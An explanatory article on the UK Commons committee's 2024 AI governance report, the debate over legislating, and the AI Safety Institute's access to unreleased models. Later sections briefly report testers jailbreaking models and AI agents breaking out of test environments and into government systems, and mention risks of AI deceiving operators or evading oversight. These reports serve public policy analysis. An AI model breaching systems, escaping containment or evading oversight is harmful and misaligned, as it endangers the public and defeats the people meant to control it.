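# The House of Commons report "Governance of artificial intelligence" of May 2024

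## The inquiry, the report and its reception

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* is a report on how the United Kingdom should regulate AI, written by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs. The committee, chaired by the Conservative former science minister Greg Clark, published it on 28 May 2024 after a nineteen-month inquiry. Parliament was to dissolve two days later for a general election, so the committee wrote for whichever government came next. It backed the policy of regulating AI through existing regulators, but said the next government should be ready to legislate. It also asked that government to name any developer that had refused to let the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, examine a model before release.

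### What a select committee can do

A select committee examines the work of a government department on behalf of the House of Commons. The Liaison Committee, on which all the select committees' chairs sit, noted in *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026) that the system dates from 1979. A select committee can collect written evidence, question ministers and outsiders in public, and publish recommendations, but it cannot compel the government to follow them.

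The committee can expect a government response to its report. This is a formal written reply, and ministers have two months to produce it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Governing the ungovernable* (2024). The committee then publishes the reply as a "special report" of its own, so a document that ministers wrote is numbered as a committee report.

Clark's committee had eleven members: six Conservatives, four from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. Its job was to examine the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and to check that policy across government rested on sound scientific evidence. The inquiry had already begun when DSIT, whose policy it went on to assess, was created in February 2023.

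### The policy under examination

When the MPs began, they expected a government White Paper on AI, a document in which ministers set out their plans, before the end of 2022. DSIT published it on 29 March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed to start without an AI law, though they expected at some later point to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to five principles:

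- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right)

Existing regulators were to apply these principles in their own sectors. Ofcom, for instance, would apply them to communications and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority to finance. Ministers wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules" that applied regardless of how people use a given system.

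The government consulted on the White Paper and confirmed the approach in its response of 6 February 2024, arguing that a scheme without statutory force was easier to adapt. It added £10 million to build regulators' expertise, a steering committee to coordinate them, and a promise to review whether they had the legal powers they needed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for that review, and in a committee statement the same day, Clark called it a welcome first step. Fourteen regulators had until the end of April to publish their plans for AI.

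### Nineteen months of evidence

The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022 to examine the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and what the government was proposing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* inquiry page lists the deadline for written evidence as 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

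Oral hearings began in January 2023 with two Oxford researchers, machine-learning professor Michael Osborne and doctoral student Michael Cohen. The MPs then took evidence on areas where AI was already in use or causing problems. They questioned Google, Microsoft and BT in February, medical researchers in early March, and teachers and exam specialists on the day the White Paper came out. In May they heard from UK Music and the actors' union Equity, and then from the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

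In its interim report, published on 31 August 2023, the committee listed the Twelve Challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet and called for a narrow AI bill that autumn. The government's reply appeared on 16 November, according to the publications list on UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* record. It took eleven weeks, a little over the usual two months.

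A second round of hearings focused on whether the government's approach could work. Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority gave evidence in October 2023, and the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, followed in December with her department's most senior official, Sarah Munby. By the end, the MPs had received over 100 written submissions and heard 33 witnesses. They had also visited Boston, Washington and the European Union institutions in Brussels.

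Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024. The committee met the next day to agree its text, and its formal minutes list five members present: Stephen Metcalfe (who chaired in Clark's absence), Chris Clarkson, Tracey Crouch, James Davies and Katherine Fletcher. They agreed paragraphs 1 to 211 and the summary, and the minutes record no divisions (formal votes). All five were Conservatives, so the agreement was not cross-party, although nothing in the minutes suggests that the absent members, who included Labour and SNP MPs, disagreed.

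### What the committee concluded

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the government had chosen a reasonable approach but had not yet equipped regulators to carry it out. Its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, says that working through existing regulators "is right". But the MPs thought that success would depend on the regulators' powers, coordination and money, and they called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". They said the next government should legislate if the regulators and developers' voluntary promises proved inadequate to deal with the harms. Because some AI models work as a "black box", whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, the committee wanted regulators to put more effort into testing what such models produce. It presented its answers to the Twelve Challenges as provisional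 illustrations of possible policy.

The report has eight chapters and ends with 62 conclusions and recommendations. After the introduction, Chapter 2 covers the benefits of AI and its drawbacks, including its use of electricity and water. Chapter 3 deals with legislation and Chapter 4 with the regulators. In Chapter 5, on the use of AI in government and business, the committee asked ministers to extend a transparency standard for algorithms, from January 2025, to all public bodies that departments sponsor (paragraph 77). Chapter 6 concerns the AI Safety Institute. Chapter 7 compares the United States, where President Biden's executive order bound only federal bodies, with the European Union, whose AI Act critics had called top-down and prescriptive. The MPs concluded that Britain could take its own approach but should adopt what worked elsewhere (paragraph 132). Chapter 8 returns to the Twelve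 Challenges.

### How people read it

Most coverage summarised the report, but outlets differed in what they put first. The radio station LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) led with funding, as did the trade site Tech Monitor, which also reported the committee's warning about deepfakes in the election campaign. Research Professional News led with the AI Safety Institute's recruitment and its reported difficulty in getting access to unreleased models. The law firm Wiggin's *AI Governance* summarised all twelve challenges with almost no comment.

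Not every summary of the report was accurate. The committee wrote only of "suggestions" that the institute had been refused access to AI models, and added "if true". Rowe reported the refusal as fact in *MPs on AI*, an article for a security trade magazine.

The fullest news account, Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, set the report beside a July 2023 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that examines the social effects of data and AI. The institute had found that "large swathes" of the economy had no regulator, or only a partial one. For example, nobody monitored recruitment comprehensively, and oversight of schools and policing was uneven. This objection to the government's policy is harder to answer than a shortage of money, because more funding for existing regulators does not help where no regulator exists. The magazine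 also asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, but got no answer, possibly because departments keep quiet during election campaigns. The only academic it quoted, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, was discussing commitments that companies had made in Seoul in May 2024, not the MPs' report.

Substantive comment on the report came mainly from people who advise clients or members. The sharpest was *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The firm wrote that the committee had "rushed out" its report and was, "in a very British understated way", sceptical of the government's approach. It thought the MPs saw that approach as unravelling, and that the stronger coordination the MPs wanted would amount to an AI regulator "in all but name".

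Tech Monitor read the same text as an endorsement of the "broad thrust" of policy, and was closer on the principle. The committee said outright that working through existing regulators was right, and the steering committee it wanted could direct regulators only where necessary and while respecting their independence. Gilbert + Tobin's point about confidence had some basis, however, because the MPs warned at paragraph 40 that gaps in regulators' powers, which Parliament no longer had time to fix, could "undermine the UK's overall approach". The firm was less reliable on detail. It left out a "not" when describing the committee's position on international rules, and so wrongly reported that the committee favoured harmonisation for its own sake.

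The text gives some support to the charge of haste. Several footnotes cite web pages that the committee's staff consulted on 23 May, the day the members approved the report. The recommendations also switch between "the Government", "the next Government" and "the current Government, or its successor". The hurry affected the final drafting and the date of publication, but the last ministerial hearing had taken place five months earlier.

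Publishers had a different complaint, which was more about the policy than the MPs. *New report*, by the PPA, the trade body for magazine publishers, welcomed the committee's call for a licensing system for copyrighted works used to train AI. But it argued that sector-by-sector regulation could hardly help publishers, because the companies that copy their articles are AI developers. The PPA noted that the committee no longer existed, and planned to lobby for an AI bill after the election.

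### A reply from a different government

All select committees ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, so Clark and his colleagues could not call ministers back or press for a reply. The government's two months to respond would have run out at the end of July. In June, the law firm Lewis Silkin doubted that whoever won the election on 4 July could meet that deadline. Labour won, and the new government missed it. MPs elected Chi Onwurah to chair the new committee on 11 September.

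The government's response came out on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), more than seven months after the report. For over three of those months, there was no committee to receive it. The election is a weaker explanation for the four months after Onwurah took the chair. One plausible reason for that delay is that Labour ministers needed their own policy before they could answer questions first put to Conservatives. They used the response to promise a consultation on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, the technology lawyers' society.

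### The end of the department

DSIT lasted another eighteen months. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, and that evening *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026) reported that the department would be abolished. Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), reported that ministers confirmed this in a written statement the next day, with the changes taking effect immediately where possible. According to the same account, supporters of the merger, including Greg Clark, argued that DSIT had focused too much on AI and neglected research in the rest of the economy.

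The department's work went to three other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the testing institute (by then the AI Security Institute) to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department.

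This left Onwurah's committee without a department to examine. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that its members complained in early August that "vital issues" were going unattended. On 15 September they held a hearing on the closure. The House had probably changed their remit by then. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) had reported that MPs would approve new standing orders on 14 September, making a Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee responsible for examining the business department. The Liaison Committee was using the new name a day later.

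Onwurah's committee is now the Science and Technology Committee, the name it had before 2023. Its official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, not the AI Security Institute or the team in charge of AI strategy. The committee is still interested in AI, as are the people who write to it. In October 2026 it published the results of a public call for topics, *What should MPs put under the microscope* (2026), and AI was one of the recurring concerns in more than 300 responses.

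## Whether to pass a law on AI

In its interim report of August 2023, the committee asked ministers to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November, which would set out the government's bills for the coming session of Parliament. The MPs said that the "due regard" duty planned in the White Paper was enough by itself to justify a bill. In May 2024 the committee asked only that the next government be ready to pass an AI law.

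The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued for a bill in the last session before the election because it thought the country would otherwise have no AI law until "late 2025", nearly three years after the White Paper. The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. Nine days later, the government answered the committee's interim report, saying it wanted to learn more about AI models and their risks and did not want to rush.

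### Donelan's reasons for waiting

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, defended that decision before the MPs on 13 December 2023. *Oral evidence* (2023), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, records that she accepted every country would have to legislate eventually. But she said a bill took about a year to pass and the next models would arrive within six months, so testing agreements with the companies were a quicker way to act. She added that no country yet fully understood the risks, and that a law written too soon might get them wrong and stifle innovation, as some EU member states feared their own AI Act would. People in Brussels had also told her that the EU's AI Office would not be fully working for two to three years, whereas the British institute could already evaluate models.

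Greg Clark asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles. Donelan did not really answer. She said that regulators had to follow the law anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI. Clark pointed out that ministers themselves had said they would need a law on that aspect. She agreed that a law would come eventually, but said that the White Paper had not promised a bill in that Parliament.

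Donelan's reasons are stronger against a law on advanced models than against the bill the MPs had proposed. Ministers can require Ofcom to consider fairness without knowing what next year's models can do. If a law takes a year and new models appear every six months, her objection about speed will also apply no matter how long a government waits to start.

### The government's conditions

Two months later, in February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to the White Paper consultation with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out when ministers would act. It has a section on new responsibilities for developers of "highly capable general-purpose" systems. According to a legal commentary co-written by Oli Jones, ministers admitted that their approach might miss serious risks from these systems, which have too many uses to fit within any single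 regulator's remit. But they thought that even narrow rules, if introduced too early, could miss the real risks or quickly become outdated.

A press release of the same month, the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, described this as a case for "further targeted binding requirements" on a small number of organisations. Ministers would introduce them if:

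- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- the government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks

Ministers seem to have wanted all four conditions to hold. The second condition is odd because it depends on the government's own preparation. Ministers who had not yet designed a remedy could say the condition was not met, however serious the risk. But the Financial Times reported in April 2024 that officials were starting to draft legislation that would probably limit the production of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

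### Paragraphs 33 to 35

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report too late for any bill to pass before the election. At paragraph 33, it told the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient, rather than to legislate regardless. The existing approach relied on the work of regulators, existing law and the voluntary commitments of leading developers. The committee's test for legislating covered both current harms and possible future ones, so it was wider than the government's, which concerned only the most capable models, though no more precise.

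At paragraph 34, the committee asked the government to say more, in its response to the report, about the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate. It suggested measures of how well models perform, or of the computing power that developers use to train them. At paragraph 35, it asked the next government to lay a review before Parliament every quarter. Each review would assess how well the current approach was working, summarise technical developments relevant to the criteria, and say whether the criteria had been met.

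Under this procedure, ministers would choose the criteria, gather the evidence and decide whether their own policy of voluntary measures had failed. The MPs did not give an independent body, such as the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, a role in this. Nor did they say that ministers would have to introduce a bill once the criteria were met. Quarterly reviews would still have been useful, because MPs could have questioned ministers about each written judgement.

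Getting evidence was a harder problem, because the government cannot tell whether a voluntary commitment is working without knowing what a company does before it releases a model. The company holds most of that information, and the AI Safety Institute, which is not a regulator, had no power to demand it. A developer that withheld information would break the spirit of the voluntary system and also hide evidence that the system was failing.

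The suggested triggers also fit the condition badly. Paragraph 33 is about whether safeguards are failing, but training compute measures roughly how powerful a model may be. A very large model may harm nobody, and an employer can use a small one to discriminate against thousands of applicants. Complaints and regulators' case files would be better evidence of harms like that discrimination. Measures of capability make more sense for future dangers, because if a bill takes a year, ministers who wait for a serious incident won't have a law until at least a year after it.

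### Acting early or waiting

The best evidence for waiting to legislate was the EU's experience. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK told the MPs that the European approach was "a model of how not to do it". President Macron of France complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented.

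Parliament's timetable was the best argument for acting early. A government that lets one session go by may wait years for the next opportunity, and the committee's estimate of late 2025 proved too optimistic. The committee's narrow bill carried little of the risk that worried Donelan, since the duty would have fallen on regulators and ministers could have revised the principles as they learned more. By contrast, it was reasonable in 2023 to spend some time testing models before writing binding rules for developers, but that reason for waiting became weaker with each year of testing.

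### The European and American rules

The final report compared two other systems as they stood in May 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, most uses of AI face no new requirements. The Act bans a few uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as recruitment. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect that August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Donelan therefore had some reason to doubt how fast the EU could put its law into practice.

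The committee was less accurate about the United States. It concluded that President Biden's order of October 2023 bound only federal bodies, but paragraph 100 of its own report describes testing and reporting requirements for private developers of the most powerful models. These requirements rested on a Cold War law about emergency control of industry and applied above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU set its threshold for models that might pose "systemic" risks at 10²⁵. The MPs thus had two working examples of the kind of trigger they asked for at paragraph 34, but they did not say whether either would suit Britain.

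On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. A policy that rests on ministers' decisions could be reversed just as quickly. This is a reason to legislate, though the committee did not give it.

### Labour's promise

Labour took office with a firmer position than the committee's. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for binding the developers of the most powerful AI models. This was a commitment only to seek legislation, and the list of bills for the session did not include one on AI. In a Lords debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a minister repeated the commitment to binding requirements for the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models.

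The government used nearly the same phrase in its January 2025 reply to the committee. *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes ministers promising to consult "shortly" on "highly targeted" legislation. This went further than the MPs had asked, since they wanted a law only if the existing approach failed. The proposal was also narrower. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* reports that ministers thought existing regulators were best placed to apply the rules to most other uses of AI. The policy was close to the one Conservative ministers had outlined a year earlier, but without the conditions.

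Once the conditions were removed and the government had decided to legislate, it no longer needed the committee's triggers as a test for whether to do so. It still had to define which models the law would cover, and the consultation was to deal with that question, according to *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note by A&O Shearman, another law firm. This was the closest ministers came to answering paragraph 34. Neither Wiggin nor Whittaker mentions any promise of quarterly reviews, and the government appears never to have published either triggers or reviews.

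Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025, based on the government's response to its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for expanding the use of AI. The consultation did not happen that spring. The quarterly reviews would have been most useful at this point, because ministers would have had to explain every three months why they were still relying on an approach they had promised to change.

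### Pressure in 2026

The parliamentary session that opened in 2026 has not produced an AI law either. On 4 June peers discussed the subject in Grand Committee, where the House of Lords debates but does not vote. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Alexander compares AI to nuclear technology, which also has civilian and military uses. She thought governments were more squeamish about regulating AI partly because private companies, rather than government laboratories, were developing it. She said Britain also feared that regulation would slow its economy, but she argued that regulation was compatible with growth. She noted that ministers were already legislating across sectors on cybersecurity and pressed the minister on timing.

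Lord Harper, a Conservative who had served in the government that devised the principles-based approach, defended it in the same debate. He wanted existing regulators to adopt the principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator. His position is compatible with some legislation, since the bill that Clark's committee wanted in 2023 would have given regulators a legal reason to do what he described.

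In September, ministers admitted that parts of the abolished DSIT had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made a much broader demand than the 2024 report had. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. The committee's recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

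Ministers were not persuaded. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

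John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law, because it offers little control over models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

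### The measures of 12 October 2026

Within days Narayan's tone changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement followed reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had tried to break into government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada.

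The government's most definite plan was to extend two pilot schemes in which advanced AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. Officials were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

Ministers promised only to "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Possible changes included ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government said it wanted to cover the risk of AI systems evading human oversight.

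Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. They did not go far enough to answer the committee's condition. A cybersecurity law would probably apply more directly to the operators of essential services than to the developers of AI models. Narayan appealed to those developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he announced no legal duty to that effect.

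### "Guardrails for growth"

Five weeks later another select committee called for such duties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. They pointed out that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and they identified ten gaps:

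- no definition of acceptable harms, or of thresholds for risk
- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
- no requirement to provide evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop the use of a model
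- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The first gap is close to what Clark's committee, in paragraph 34, had asked ministers to fill. The MPs of 2026 also, in effect, assessed the condition in paragraph 33 when they found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the government and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. They had evidence that their predecessors lacked, including cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments and entering government systems.

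The committee did not think one law would be enough. It proposed targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

Its report also describes the main difficulty with a purely British law, which is that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms outside UK jurisdiction. The EU dealt with this by applying its Act to foreign companies that put a system on the European market. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, and some companies might delay or withhold products. This approach would work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall the copies. That is one reason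 to pursue a convention as well. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure one. The government has until 18 January 2027 to reply.

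## The AI Safety Institute's access to unreleased models

Clark's committee was already concerned in May 2024 about one of those ten gaps, the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models. A news report the month before had suggested that only one leading developer was letting the AI Safety Institute (AISI) test its models before release.

### What ministers wanted AISI to do

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce. That June, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The taskforce became AISI in November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

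The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out its own safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The first evaluations were to look at:

- help that a model could give to criminals or terrorists, for example with hacking or biological weapons
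- harm to society, including bias and manipulation
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

Companies already ran tests of this kind, but they had no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret government knowledge about weapons or cyber-attacks. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the MPs that relying on developers alone meant "companies marking their own homework" while under pressure to get products to market.

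Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained that pressure in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023. OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it. Clifford thought this was responsible, but said it was possible only because OpenAI had no significant competitor at the time. He said that every month OpenAI spent testing its next model would be a month without customers.

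Ministers did not make AISI responsible for release decisions, and it would not certify any system as safe, so a company could release a model even after AISI's tests had found a danger. AISI also could not compel a company to hand over a model. The department hoped that AISI's evaluations would act as an early warning system, but admitted that they might not reveal everything a model could do.

### The agreement at Bletchley Park

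Clifford called the testing agreement "a landmark". He said the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for "the most extreme risks" before releasing them. He expected those models in 2024. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and their national security bodies would take part.

Clifford counted nine companies, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee repeated that number in its final report. The report's footnote lists ten because it names Google and Google DeepMind separately. The others are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company took part. Clifford said Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that the organisers had never thought it appropriate to discuss such "intrusive" testing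 with China.

He said governments should be able to test a model at least in the form in which the public would get it. Testers could use a chatbot as the public would, but they needed access to the whole model if the company planned to publish it, and the ability to retrain it if customers would be able to. AISI's existing agreements with companies also guaranteed that developers would not use its test questions in future models. Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, had worried that a model might learn from the tests and pass something useful to an attacker.

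Clifford mentioned no minimum period for testing and no duty to delay a release if the testers found a problem. The official record was a statement by the summit's chair rather than a contract. A company that showed AISI a model two days before launch could claim to have kept its word. A company that worked only with the American government could arguably claim the same, because the promise was to work with "governments" and Clifford did not say that AISI had to be given every model.

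### The evidence that companies were holding back

In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models. It chose them by how widely available they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated partly from the computing power used in training. On 17 April Michelle Donelan was asked in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she did not confirm any.

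Two days later the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed a model, Gemini, to be tested before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who liked the idea of testing before release but thought it very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

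AISI published its first detailed results on 20 May. They covered five models that were already public, identified only by colours. Several could answer expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as someone with a doctorate. All were easy to "jailbreak", meaning that a carefully worded prompt could get round their safeguards. Such results are useful even after release, but by then anyone can exploit the weaknesses the testers find.

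This was weak evidence that companies had refused access. Donelan may have stayed silent because of confidentiality agreements, and a company that has "yet to" share a model may not have one ready. The Bletchley promise applied to the next generation of models, and in April 2024 some of the companies had not released theirs. Clark's committee had held its last ministerial hearing in December, so it never questioned Donelan about Politico's report at a hearing.

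### Paragraphs 89 to 92

The committee praised AISI's researchers at paragraph 89 and said the institute had played a "decisive role" in shaping British policy. At paragraph 90 it said that if AISI had indeed been unable to test unreleased models, this would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI.

In paragraph 91, the MPs asked the government for a list of the models that AISI had tested before release, with the nature of each test and a summary of the findings. They also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change when asked. AISI could not insist on changes, so the answer to the last question would have shown whether its access was making anyone safer.

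In paragraph 92, the MPs asked which models AISI had been unable to access, and why. They said that if a developer had refused access, the government should name it and set out the developer's reasons. They hedged by writing that a refusal would break the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park, although their own report listed the companies that had made the agreement.

The committee's press notice was firmer, and someone who read only that could have concluded that the refusals were established fact. That may explain Rowe's mistake.

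### Whether naming companies would have helped

Because the agreement was voluntary, publicity was almost the only penalty available. The companies had made their promise at a summit of world leaders, so breaking it openly would have embarrassed them. Publicity could also make competition fairer. If one company holds back a model for a month of testing and another does not, the second gets a month's head start, and naming it would take away some of that advantage.

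Even if a company agrees to take part, good testing may also require the full model, versions with fewer safeguards and help from the developer's engineers. A company worried about bad publicity could stay off the list of refusers by offering a late or shallow test, from which AISI would learn very little. Publishing every change that a developer had declined to make could also make AISI's advice look like a regulator's order, and companies might become more guarded in discussing their models' faults.

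A routine list of the models tested before release, with dates and the type of access, would probably have been more useful than naming companies. Readers could have seen which developers were missing, and ministers would not have had to decide whether a delay or a partial test counted as a refusal. The report asked for most of this information in paragraph 91, but its demand in paragraph 92 to name companies got more attention.

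### The government's reply and the first published tests

The Labour government withheld many of the details when it replied in January 2025, saying they were commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some findings, especially if they describe a weakness the developer has not fixed, but a poor reason for concealing that a test took place. AISI had already published reports on two such tests.

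The institute carried out both evaluations jointly with its American counterpart. The first, published in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that they could routinely get round the safeguards in the version they were given. The second, published in December, covered OpenAI's o1. In the American institute's hacking tests, o1 solved several cryptography problems that earlier models had not, but its abilities were otherwise broadly similar to theirs.

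Two of the three companies that Politico had described as holding back had given access by the end of the year, without ministers naming any company. This supports the committee's caution in writing "if true". Pressure may still have been necessary, since the companies knew that journalists and MPs were watching.

In the same reply, ministers promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would provide for its existence and powers. The promise depended on the AI bill, which the government has still not introduced. A statutory footing would not necessarily solve the access problem, because the Act could still leave AISI dependent on companies agreeing to share their models.

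A month later the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it away from part of its original remit and closer to the "most extreme risks" that companies had agreed at Bletchley to have tested.

The voluntary arrangement worked fairly well for some time afterwards. In 2026 the institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models and with attracting skilled staff to government on lower salaries than companies pay. But they warned that its whole way of working depended on developers' goodwill.

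### The White House steps in

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get early access to these either, according to reports cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

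The reason, Politico reported on 24 September, was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

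There is some sense in this, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government will want to protect its own systems first. But Britain also wants to protect its systems, and it would have to wait.

Clark's committee had assumed that if AISI could not get a model, the developer was responsible. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible. Journalists had already named the companies and published the official reason, so a British minister who followed paragraph 92 would have had little to add. The companies could also have answered that they were doing what their own government had asked.

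The dispute seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, said that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to requests for comment. Even if the Telegraph was right, developers still had no duty to share their models.

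### A legal power to see the models

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's "Guardrails for growth" called AISI's work "invaluable". It said that voluntary cooperation had made this work possible but did not guarantee access to new models before release. The MPs recommended ways to close this gap and also wanted the government to protect the existing cooperation. Protecting that cooperation makes sense because a company can obey a legal order to provide a model without helping the testers understand it.

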